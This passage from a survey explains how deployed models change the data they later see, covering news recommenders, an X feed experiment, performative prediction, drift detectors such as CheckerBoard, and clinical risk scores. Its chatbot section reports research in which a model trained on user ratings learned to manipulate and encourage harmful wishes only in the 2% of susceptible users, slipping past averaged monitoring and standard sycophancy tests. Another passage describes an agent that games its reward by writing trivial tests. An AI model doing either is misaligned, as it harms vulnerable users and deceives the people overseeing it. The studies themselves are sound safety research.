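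| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalised for shift | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scores highest of the three when judged by users' current preferences, but slightly below zero when judged by their initial preferences. The first column behaves like a moving baseline because the standard of judgement changes along with the user. Carroll and colleagues trained the penalised version on the sum of all three scores, which reduced current engagement somewhat but kept users' preferences much closer to their initial ones.

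Carroll and colleagues deliberately made some preferences easier to satisfy than others, so that a long-term recommender would gain by moving users towards them. The figures show what such a system can do when that incentive exists, not how common the incentive is. An operator would also have to estimate the last two columns, since nobody can observe preferences directly. When the team replaced the true simulated users with a model learned from logged choices, the long-term recommender's score by initial preferences was 1.28 instead of −0.08. The penalised version still scored well ahead, but the estimate made the worst recommender look better than it was.

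More recent simulations differ in how passive their users are. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 language-model agents browsed a film service that offered only action and horror. The agents' ratings of those genres rose, mainly after they had browsed more than 20 pages. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who skip some recommendations to protect their own tastes, and it cites surveys in which real users say they choose strategically. A simulation that leaves out this resistance probably overstates the drift.

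### A randomised experiment on X

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) notes that online experiments on real services often conflict, with some finding that recommenders widen what individuals consume and others that they narrow it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a recommender can change its users. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. The main sample was 4,965 people.

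Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Among people already on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no significant effect on these views.

The likely reason is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. Those who switched to it followed more conservative activists, and people who leave the algorithmic feed keep following the accounts they added there. At the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not. The accounts a person follows also shape what the algorithm shows next, so this is self-induced shift in a deployed system.

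The contrast between the two groups also shows how much the measured effect depends on the baseline. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram switched the algorithm off and found no effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this result does not rule out an effect, because the algorithm may have changed those users before the study began. Similarly, an operator who takes a baseline from people already using a recommender may be measuring users it has already changed.

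Part of the asymmetry may be due to differences the survey did not measure between people who had chosen the chronological feed and the others. Party identification and hostility towards the other party did not change. The experiment compared outcomes after one seven-week period, so it cannot show whether the shift would have continued. It also did not test whether X's training method rewarded the algorithm for causing the shift.

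### Chatbots trained on user feedback

Chatbot developers can create a similar incentive by training on users' ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked for support with harmful wishes such as drug use or theft, and some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. It learned to do so within a few rounds of training. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, it learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, responding appropriately to the rest.

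If the chatbot's behaviour changes for 2% of users, a monitor that averages over all conversations measures a change 50 times smaller than the one those users experience, which would be difficult to spot. Satisfaction, which the training maximised, rose throughout. Williams and colleagues also ran standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and the trained models often scored no worse than before. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation.

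The simulated users in this study had fixed ways of rating and conversations of one or two turns, so the chatbot found susceptible users rather than making users susceptible. Other work suggests that chatbots can also change people. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which sycophantic chatbots endorsed users' opinions almost 50% more than human judges did, and users trusted and preferred them. Training on those preferences would favour more sycophancy. In the simulations of *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), a sycophantic chatbot could lead a perfectly rational user to a false belief even when the user knew that it might be sycophantic. That result is about beliefs rather than inputs, but what people believe also affects what they ask next.

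### Removing the incentive

Since these shifts are hard to detect, several researchers have tried to remove the incentive for them instead. In the news simulation, Farquhar and colleagues changed the score that the outer loop uses to rank recommenders. They scored each recommender as if users' interests had stayed at their starting values in one version, and used the interests users would have developed under random recommendations in another. Under either score, a recommender gains nothing in the ranking by changing what people like.

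This reduced the drift in interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and it added less than 15% to the training time. The mix of users changed as much as before, which the researchers accepted because they regarded loyalty earned by good recommendations as legitimate. Interests still drifted, because people in this simulation come to like whatever they see, so even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the system's unintended side effects are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues point out that they may not be, for example if the articles a person finds most interesting are also radicalising.

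The method also needs an estimate of how users would have changed without the recommender. A simulation can provide this, but on a real service it is as hard to obtain as Q_t, the inputs that would have occurred without the system. Freezing users' interests at their starting values avoids the estimate, but works well only if those interests would have changed little without the recommender.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply a related idea to language-model agents. Their method trains an agent on the immediate reward for each step, plus an overseer's score for how helpful the step is likely to be later, which keeps the agent capable of useful long-term work. In one experiment, an agent wrote test cases for a program and then wrote the program itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write trivial tests, while MONA did not.

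The overseer has to judge each step without using its results. When the team let the score depend on results, agents could again learn to gain reward by setting up later steps, despite the short-sighted training. The outer loop in the news service created a similar incentive because it ranked short-sighted learners by how well they did after their audiences had changed. MONA can also make agents less capable, because they no longer learn good strategies that the overseer cannot understand. Its developers do not recommend it for current systems. MONA also does not prevent sycophancy in a single reply, where the chatbot gets its reward for flattery immediately.

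## An experiment that separates self-caused drift from other drift

Krueger and colleagues built their simulated news service so that the recommender caused the drift, but the operator of a real system sees only the drift and has to work out its cause. The cause matters because retraining on recent data usually helps against outside drift, whereas a model that influences its own data will still do so after retraining. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) warns that incremental learning, in which a model keeps updating as data arrive, may be ineffective when the model causes the drift.

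### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a mathematical framework for predictions that change what they predict. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If θ stands for a model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying that model. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ, but in this framework it depends on which model is deployed.

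Retraining becomes a loop in which the operator deploys a model θ_t, collects data from D(θ_t), fits θ_{t+1} to those data, and repeats. A stable point is a model that this loop leaves unchanged, because it is already the best fit for the data it produces. An optimum is the model with the lowest error on the data it produces, out of all the models the operator could deploy.

Perdomo and colleagues use biased coins to show that the two can differ. Each coin has a visible mark, x = +1 or x = −1. The model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θx, but the true probability is 1/2 + μx + εθx, where μ is the coin's natural bias and ε is the strength of the prediction's effect. Suppose μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25. Before deployment, coins marked +1 land heads 70% of the time, so the first fit gives θ = 0.2. Deploying that model raises the true figure to 75%, so the next fit gives θ = 0.25, and the one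 after that gives 0.2625. The sequence approaches μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.267, where the model predicts heads 76.7% of the time for coins marked +1 and they land heads at that rate.

The optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.4. That model predicts 90% heads for coins that land heads 80% of the time. Its average squared error is still lower than at the stable point (0.170 against 0.179), because deploying it makes the coins more predictable. Retraining does not find this model, because each fit treats the current data as given. If an operator deployed θ = 0.4, the next fit would lower θ to 0.3.

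Nothing in this example changes x, so an input monitor would record no shift. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a case in which the inputs do shift, because loan applicants adjust features such as their number of open credit lines to lower their predicted risk. An adjustable feature x becomes x − εθ, where θ is now the model's weight on that feature. When the bank retrains the model, each adjustable feature shifts by ε times the change in its weight, and the shifts stop once the weights settle.

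Whether the weights settle depends on the strength of the feedback. Perdomo and colleagues prove that each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, where ε limits how far the data move per unit of change in the model, β limits how fast the slope of the loss function changes, and γ is the loss function's minimum curvature. If this ratio is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable point. In the coin example, each round leaves a quarter of the remaining distance. With stronger feedback, a stable point may not exist. Suppose a model predicts one number between 0 and 1, and every outcome is 0 if that number is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

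A system can reach a stable point and still perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest error on its own data. Even so, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, describes finding a stable point as the first algorithmic goal. A monitor with a moving baseline stops raising alerts at a stable point, whether the model performs well or badly there.

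### Why passive data cannot show the cause

Suppose m_t is a news audience's average interest in sport at step t, and a monitor records m_t plus some random noise. The interest could be rising in either of two ways:

- Outside drift: m_{t+1} = m_t + 0.002
- Self-induced shift: m_{t+1} = m_t + 0.002a_t

Here a_t is 1 if the recommender promotes sport at step t and 0 otherwise. If the recommender always promotes sport, the two lines produce the same stream. Every window, baseline and statistical test then gives the same result for both, however much data the operator collects. To tell them apart, the operator has to change a_t, for instance by pausing the promotion of sport and checking whether interest keeps rising.

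Logging the recommendations along with the inputs does not help here, because the recommendations never vary. Even when they do vary, logging them may not help if the input fully determines each one. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove this for effects on outcomes in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. Suppose a model always predicts 2x for an input x, and the outcomes average 3x. The prediction may have added 2x to an x that would have occurred anyway, or it may have added nothing. More data from the same model cannot distinguish these two cases, because the prediction never varies independently of the input.

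Passive data can still help locate the part of the data-generating process that changed. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) reports that, in simulated streams, changes in different parts leave different patterns. For instance, a change in how the target depends on the inputs can lower a model's accuracy without altering the inputs. These patterns do not show whether the deployed model caused the change, because in the sport example the same part changes in the same way whether or not the model caused it.

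### How CheckerBoard works

Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, built a detector that makes the necessary change on purpose. They call it CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, performative drift being the data-stream literature's name for self-induced shift that a model's predictions cause. For a task with two classes, 0 and 1, it works as follows:

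1. Divide the range of one input feature into bands, and predict 1 for every item in one band and 0 for every item in the next, whatever the items' true classes. If the feature runs from −1 to 1 and the bands have width 1, the upper half gets 1 and the lower half gets 0.
2. After a set number of items, called the trial length, swap the two predictions. Keep swapping after every trial.
3. In each trial, take the first 100 items and the last 100. Among the items that received a given prediction, calculate how much the share of correct predictions changed between the two windows, and do the same for the share of wrong ones.
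4. At the end of the stream, compare the two sets of changes with a Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether the values in one set tend to be larger than those in the other.

Suppose correct predictions attract more inputs of the same kind, as when a lender approves a loan and similar applicants follow. During the first trial, true 1s become more common in the upper half of the range, where the pattern predicts 1. After the swap, true 0s become more common there instead. Outside drift does not depend on the predictions, so its effects should roughly cancel over many swaps.

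The researchers tested the method on an artificial stream from 200 sources. Each source produces items of one class near one point on the feature's range, and its weight determines how often the generator draws from it. The weights start at random values between 0 and 1. Whenever an item receives its target prediction, its source gains a fixed amount of weight, σ, which sets the strength of the feedback. By default, each run had 100,000 items, split into 100 trials of 1,000. The significance level was 0.01, and there were 50 repetitions.

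### What it detected

When the stream contained no feedback, CheckerBoard still reported feedback in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the experiment. Gower-Winter and colleagues regard this as a low rate and note that the false alarm often came from only one of the two classes. But a test at a significance level of 0.01 should give a false alarm only about 1% of the time. Part of the excess probably comes from step 4. The correct and wrong shares in a window add up to 100%, so the changes in one determine the changes in the other, but the Mann–Whitney test assumes that the two sets of changes are independent. By a rough calculation, this dependence alone would raise the false alarm rate for each class to about 7%.

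Longer trials improved detection because the feedback had more time to build up before each swap. Stronger feedback was also easier to detect. In one variant, correct predictions made similar inputs rarer, as when fraudsters abandon a method that a bank has learned to catch. CheckerBoard detected this feedback in every run at σ = 0.01, in half the runs at 0.001, and in 4% at 0.0001. It raised false alarms in 10% of runs without feedback, so it effectively could not detect feedback at the weakest setting.

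Outside drift produced few false detections, whether the researchers moved all the sources to new positions at random moments or, in other runs, let them slide slowly along the range. Sudden moves hid real feedback only when they came more often than the swaps. Gower-Winter and colleagues describe a case that would fool the method, in which a cluster of inputs drifts from one band into the next before a trial ends. A regular cycle could also fool it. For example, if the swaps followed the cycle of day and night, a daily change in the inputs would look like a response to the predictions. Swapping at random times would reduce this risk.

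### The comparison with ordinary drift detectors

Gower-Winter and colleagues ran two ordinary detectors, ADWIN and DDM, on the same kind of stream. ADWIN adjusts the length of its window, and DDM tracks a model's error rate and raises an alarm when that rate rises. Both need a model to make predictions, so the researchers paired each with two simple classifiers. The threshold classifier predicts 1 for inputs above zero and 0 for the rest, and the random classifier predicts at random.

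With the threshold classifier, ADWIN reliably detected the self-induced shift at every strength except the weakest, and did better than CheckerBoard. This is partly because the threshold classifier pushes the inputs the same way for the whole stream, so the shift accumulates, whereas CheckerBoard reverses its push every 1,000 items and has a much smaller effect to detect. ADWIN is the better choice for an operator who only wants to know that the inputs are changing, but it also raises alarms for outside drift, and its alarms don't show which kind occurred.

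DDM detected nothing at any strength. The inputs that the threshold classifier predicted correctly became more common, so its error rate fell instead of rising, as it did in the news service.

With the random classifier, neither ADWIN nor DDM reliably detected drift. This was the correct result, because random guesses favour no part of the input range and so caused no self-induced shift.

### Detection before the stable point

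An operator would rather not hand the whole stream to a pattern that ignores the truth. Gower-Winter and colleagues therefore tried sending some of the items to a model and the rest to CheckerBoard. With the random classifier, up to 75% of the items could go to the model before detection dropped significantly. The threshold classifier was much more of a problem, as the share of runs with a detection shows:

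| Items sent to the threshold classifier | Bands of width 1 | Bands of width 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 58% | 100% |
| 50% | 4% | 12% |
| 99% | 2% | 0% |

The threshold classifier quickly drives the stream to saturation, a state much like a stable point. Nearly all inputs above zero then belong to class 1 and nearly all those below zero to class 0. The distribution has stopped changing, so there is no change left to detect. Narrower bands delay saturation because the pattern always contradicts the classifier in part of each half, but they were not enough when half the items went to the classifier. The researchers suggest starting with CheckerBoard alone and gradually handing items over to the classifier.

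An anchored baseline would still show the displacement, as in the news service, but not its cause. In Perdomo and colleagues' framework, an operator could still find the cause by deploying a different model, because D(θ) depends only on the model in use. In real systems, the distribution may also depend on what came before. In the experiment on X, switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no significant effect on their political views, so a test this late can miss the cause.

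### What the test costs

CheckerBoard alternates each band's prediction between 1 and 0 from one trial to the next, so over a full cycle about half of its predictions are wrong, whatever the mix of classes. That may be tolerable for film recommendations, but for loans or medical treatment it would mean knowingly mistreating people. Gower-Winter and colleagues accept that operators need another method where deliberate errors are unethical or infeasible.

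It also needs the true class of every item it uses, so it is not purely an input monitor. As published, it runs its statistical test once, after all 100,000 items, which is too late for a system that saturates early in the stream. The researchers say that sliding windows could turn it into a continuous monitor, but repeated testing would then produce more false alarms unless the operator corrected for the repetition.

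The researchers also added artificial feedback to three existing datasets. The method detected it almost perfectly in the water quality and loan approval data, except at the weakest strength, but detected nothing for either class in the credit-card fraud data. Only 0.172% of those transactions are fraudulent, so about one in six windows of 100 transactions contains a fraud. With or without feedback, a prediction of "legitimate" is therefore almost always correct and a prediction of "fraud" almost always wrong, so the shares in step 3 can hardly change.

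Gower-Winter and colleagues knew of no real dataset with established performative drift, so all their results come from simulated feedback. They don't know how their values of σ compare with the strength of feedback in a real system. The experiments are good evidence that swapping predictions can separate the two causes, but they don't show how many items an operator would need for a real test.

### Adding noise instead of errors

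*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) describes an older method that disturbs the system much less. The operator adds a small random number to each published prediction, then checks whether the model's next prediction for the same item depends on that number. Because the number was generated at random, only feedback can explain a connection between the two. If the next prediction rises by β for each unit of added noise, β measures the feedback.

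The standard error of β is roughly s/(σ√n), where s is the natural variation in the next prediction, σ is now the standard deviation of the added noise, and n is the number of items. With s = 0.5, σ = 0.1 and 100,000 items, it is about 0.016, so a feedback of 0.05 would be about three standard errors from zero. Halving the noise would require four times as many items for the same precision. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) notes that adding more noise makes the feedback estimate more precise but the published predictions worse. It adds that engineers have to withhold the original predictions from other teams, or feedback could pass through those instead.

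Wager and colleagues tried the method on search engine logs, to which they added feedback with about half a dozen rules. The method recovered the general shape of the feedback, even though the rules broke its assumption that feedback simply adds to the next prediction. However, it cannot detect feedback that raises every prediction by the same amount. It can also miss an effect that spreads across the whole audience, such as the rise in sport in the earlier example, because it compares each item's noise with that item's own next prediction.

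### Testing before deployment

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, run the experiment earlier, while an organisation is still collecting its training data. Their method, OPAB, assigns each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin flip, then tests whether outcomes differ between the two groups. The coin flip is necessary because an expert's predictions depend on the case. Patients a doctor expects to die will die more often than others, even if the prediction has no effect on them.

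They also derive how many cases the test needs. If the outcome occurs with probability a₀ after a prediction of 0 and a₁ after a prediction of 1, the number per group at a significance level of 0.05 is

N = 3.84 × [2(a₀ + a₁) − (a₀ + a₁)²] / [2(a₀ − a₁)²]

Detecting a difference between 30% and 50% takes about 47 cases per group, one between 50% and 52% about 4,800, and one between 50% and 51% about 19,000. These sizes give the test only about an even chance of success, because the expected difference just reaches significance. An 80% chance takes roughly twice as many cases. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for settings where the available number of cases is too small to detect the difference. A small effect in a hospital with few suitable patients would fall into one of these regions.

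OPAB avoids saturation because no model has had time to change anything yet. But it detects effects on outcomes, not on later inputs, and its simplest form assumes that predictions affect everyone in the same way. If a prediction helped one group and harmed another equally, the average difference could be zero. A random prediction is also as likely to be wrong as one from CheckerBoard's pattern, so the ethical difficulty remains if anyone acts on it.

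### Looking for variation that already exists

Ordinary operation sometimes provides the variation that an experiment would create. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three such cases, all of which require a record of the predictions. In the first, the system already adds randomness to its predictions, for instance to protect privacy. In the second, the model is more complex than the natural relationship between input and outcome. If outcomes would otherwise follow a straight line and the model's predictions follow a curve, any matching curve in the outcomes must come from the predictions. In the third, the model sorts cases into classes at a cutoff. A jump in outcomes exactly at the cutoff then indicates that the predictions affect outcomes, provided that everything else changes smoothly there.

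The second and third cases also assume that the effects of the input and the prediction add together. All three assume that the inputs do not shift, so they do not directly apply when the makeup of the audience changes.

Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, allow the inputs to change over time. They consider an outside auditor who wants to know how a video platform's recommendations affect what people watch. The auditor cannot experiment on the platform, but outside events can serve as a substitute. When the price of Bitcoin rises, for example, more people watch videos about it, and the platform adjusts its recommendations in response.

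One such shock is generally not enough, because the new viewing habits may fully determine the new recommendations. Two shocks in successive periods can be enough, because current recommendations depend partly on earlier ones. The first shock can therefore leave two users with different recommendations even if they now watch the same things, and the auditor can compare what they watch next. This works only if the platform responds strongly enough to the shocks, the next step depends only on the recent past, and the outside shocks are independent over time.

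Such assumptions warrant caution. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) compared randomised experiments on an online platform with observational studies of users who had chosen the same treatments themselves. It tested four standard estimation methods, three of which adjust for differences between users. In all cases but one, the observational estimate had the opposite sign to the experimental one. An operator who made the same mistake with drift could conclude that a recommender was reducing a shift it was causing.

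## Clinical prediction models that change how patients are treated

An input monitor can miss a self-induced shift, so an operator might watch outcomes instead. Hospitals can do this because they record what happens to their patients. But once doctors change treatments in response to a risk score, the score affects the outcomes that the hospital later uses to judge or refit it.

The recorded outcome may then differ from the one the score was built to predict. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) gives the example of TREWS, a warning system that estimates a patient's chance of septic shock under standard care alone. When doctors respond to a warning with additional treatment, nobody can observe what would have happened to that patient under standard care.

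### A harmful model that becomes more accurate

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues describe a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to patients near the end of life. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But they are the patients who would have benefited, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

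Suppose the centre sees 1,000 patients a year, half with each kind of tumour, and used to treat them all.

| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival with radiotherapy | 70% | 50% |
| Six-month survival without it | 68% | 30% |
| Model's prediction, based on past patients | 70% | 50% |
| Radiotherapy after deployment | Yes | No |
| Six-month survival after deployment | 70% | 30% |

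Deaths within six months rise from 400 to 500 a year, but the model's AUC also rises, from 0.60 to 0.70. The AUC here is the chance that the model ranks a survivor above a patient who died, with ties counting as half. If predictions above 60% count as "will survive", the error rate falls from 40% to 30%. An input monitor detects no change, whatever baseline it uses, because the mix of incoming tumours stays the same.

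Van Amsterdam and colleagues define a model as harmful if a group of patients does worse than before, and as self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. They analyse a model with one yes-or-no feature under three conditions:

- Before deployment, doctors treated everyone or no one.
- After deployment, doctors treat only the group whose prediction is above a threshold.
- The mix of patients stays the same.

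Treatment therefore changes for only one group. A rise in AUC means that the gap in outcomes between the groups has widened, and whether that is good depends on which group changed:

| Who gets treatment after deployment | Who got it before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
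| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

These results hold however accurate a model is on past data, so high accuracy does not protect against harm. In the team's simulations, where treatment helped on average, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC of some rose by more than 0.1.

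The conditions are narrow, since doctors usually treat some patients and not others before a hospital deploys a model. The researchers leave such mixed policies, along with continuous features, to later work. They offer the table as a way to check whether a model that a hospital deployed without proper evaluation has caused harm, not as a substitute for that evaluation.

### Calibration and delay

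A calibration check compares predicted rates with observed ones. It would catch the problem at the cancer centre, where the model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 30% of them survive. However, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated after deployment only if it changes no treatments, or changes them only where treatment makes no difference. A helpful model therefore also fails the check. Whether survival is higher or lower than predicted can show whether the model helped or harmed patients, but only if nothing else that affects survival has changed.

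The usual response to poor calibration is to recalibrate. The model would then predict 30% survival for fast-growing tumours, and the centre would continue to withhold treatment. Further recalibration would change nothing, because the predictions would already match the outcomes. If the centre instead keeps the original 50% survival rate as a fixed baseline, the gap of 20 percentage points remains visible.

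Even an anchored check takes time. The centre needs outcomes from about 56 patients with fast-growing tumours before a 20-point fall in six-month survival reaches three standard errors. It sees that many patients in six weeks but must wait another six months to learn whether the last of them survived. By then it has refused treatment to about 300 patients, about 60 of whom will die within six months but would have lived longer with treatment. Once a patient's outcome is known, it is too late to help that patient, so outcome monitoring can protect only later patients.

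### When nobody treats the group any more

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) follows a similar case through a round of retraining. A hypothetical hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with a predicted survival of at least 10%. The model predicts 9% survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After several years of such decisions, the retrained model predicts 0% for similar patients. ECMO technology may have improved enough in the meantime to save some of them, but the hospital has no recent results that would show this.

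This loss of evidence can occur even when the prediction is correct. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the prediction did not cause the death, but the death is no evidence of whether treatment would have worked.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions have influenced, though this leaves the model with less data. It also suggests looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. Such patients exist only if doctors sometimes ignore the model, so a strict cutoff like the one for ECMO leaves none.

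Doctors already use some scores in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with a poor predicted outcome. They do not claim that the score has harmed anyone.

### A model that prevents the events it predicts

A successful warning system can appear to get worse. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would go into septic shock under ordinary care. A model raises 100 alerts, 50 of them for patients in that group, so it catches half of the cases and half of its alerts are correct. Doctors treat everyone with an alert and prevent 30 of those 50 shocks. The records contain 20 cases among the patients with alerts and 50 among the rest, so only 20% of alerts appear correct and the model appears to have caught 29% of cases.

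The error rate rises from 10% to 13%, although the model is as good as before. An error-based detector such as DDM could therefore flag this model but miss the harmful one at the cancer centre.

In the preprint *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect with a published model based on hospital records. They added treatments for patients the model had flagged and removed some of the bad outcomes that followed. The measured AUC fell sharply as treatment became more frequent and effective, even though the model's predictions had not changed. In a second simulation, after the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the observed figures understated the model's sensitivity (the share of cases it catches) by about 40% and the share of its alerts that were correct by about 65%.

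This makes some poor results hard to interpret. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that an external evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals had deployed, found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of hospitalisations. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite that evaluation as the kind of result that might partly reflect successful treatment. It might equally reflect a weak model, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how often clinicians follow a model's advice. If they rarely do, the model's effect on treatment cannot explain the poor figures.

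### Recalibration on treated patients

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) explains how refitting can turn an apparent decline in a model's performance into a real one. Suppose a risk score shows that a drug makes emergency admissions more likely. Doctors take their patients off it, and admissions fall. An analyst then fits a new score to the patients' original prescriptions and their later admissions. The drug now appears safer than it is, because many of the patients listed as taking it had stopped. If the new score replaces the old one, doctors lose the warning that made those patients safer.

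Repeated refitting can settle at the wrong level. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, give the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. Suppose there is a large group of such patients, and doctors treat a share of them equal to five-thirds of the predicted risk:

1. The first score correctly predicts 50%. Doctors treat 83% of the group, and the average risk falls to 17%.
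2. The refitted score predicts 17%. Doctors treat only 28%, and the risk rises to 39%.
3. The next score predicts 39%. Doctors treat 65%, and the risk falls to 24%.

The predictions eventually settle at 30% and match the outcomes exactly, so a calibration check detects no problem. But half of the patients now go untreated, compared with 17% under the first score.

The score may not settle if doctors respond to it more sharply. If they treat everyone with a score above 30% and nobody below it, the score alternates between 50% and 10% with each refit. Liley and colleagues prove that, in their model, repeated refitting always leads the score either to settle or to alternate between two values. They also show that the updated score can perform worse even when the fitting method has improved.

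Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues add that a more accurate score can make the next update worse. The more accurate score helps doctors prevent more events, so the outcomes used to refit the model differ more from those of ordinary care.

### Retraining in intensive care

Akhil Vaid and colleagues measured the effect of retraining in a 2023 simulation study in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They used records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions from two US health systems and simulated how acting on predictions would change the outcomes. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results:

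| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Hospital uses a mortality model, then retrains it once | Lost 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Hospital uses a kidney-injury model, then builds a mortality model | Mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Hospital uses both models at the same time | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Specificity here is the share of survivors whom the model does not flag. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* reports that the team held sensitivity at 90% for these comparisons, so lower specificity means more false alarms for the same number of deaths correctly predicted.

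The second scenario shows that a hospital can contaminate one model's training data by using another, because the new mortality model had never influenced anyone's care. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that preventing one condition can also prevent the death that would have followed it. The records then link the patient's early symptoms with survival, and a later model learns that link without any information about the earlier model's role.

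The admissions were real but the responses to predictions were simulated, so the percentages do not measure losses in a working hospital. Direct evidence from deployed models is scarce. Scotland's SPARRA score is a real example of the risk, though not of measured harm. The health service gives the score to family doctors to predict emergency admission within a year. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes version 4, which its developers trained on data from around 5.8 million people while doctors already had access to version 3. Where version 3 had prompted doctors to help high-risk patients, version 4 could underestimate those patients' risk.

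The developers propose showing doctors the higher of the two scores. This slightly reduces AUC and worsens calibration, but prevents the new score from hiding a risk that the old one detected. If a patient's risk has really fallen for some other reason, though, the old score may keep the displayed score too high.

They also found that a version of the new model trained once, on data up to 2014, performed as well in 2017 as in 2015, so hospitals may not always need to retrain. In other settings, retraining helps. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, a 2026 study, compared weekly retraining with none in a simulation on past records. Weekly retraining reduced the average calibration error from 0.052 to 0.031. The simulated predictions could not have affected admissions that had already happened, so the study tested retraining only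 against drift that the model did not cause.

### Trials and randomised withholding

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) points out that judging a deployed model means asking what would have happened under different care. Ordinary records may not be enough to answer that causal question.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues regard a cluster-randomised trial as the best test. The organisers randomly choose which caregivers get the model, then compare patient outcomes between the caregivers who got it and those who didn't. Balcarcel and colleagues agree, but warn that such trials are costly and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

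A hospital can continue the experiment after launch by withholding the score from randomly chosen patients. Ansari and colleagues object that once a score becomes part of standard care, withholding it may put those patients at risk. At the cancer centre, the patients with a score would be the ones at risk, because those without one would still get radiotherapy.

The time needed to detect a difference in survival depends on how many patients the hospital holds out. If the cancer centre withheld the score from 5% of its patients, about 25 of them each year would have fast-growing tumours. The centre would need about 59 such patients for a 20-point difference in survival to reach three standard errors, and enrolling them would take more than two years. With half of the patients held out, enrolment would take about five months. In both cases, the centre would also have to wait six months for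 the last outcomes. The anchored comparison described earlier needs only six weeks of patients, but a change in the patients' health or in other treatments could bias it.

### Held-out groups for refitting

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose also using held-out patients to refit the score. These patients receive ordinary care without the score, so it does not directly influence their outcomes. Patients who received a score but no treatment are not an adequate substitute, because doctors may have left them untreated for reasons not recorded in the data.

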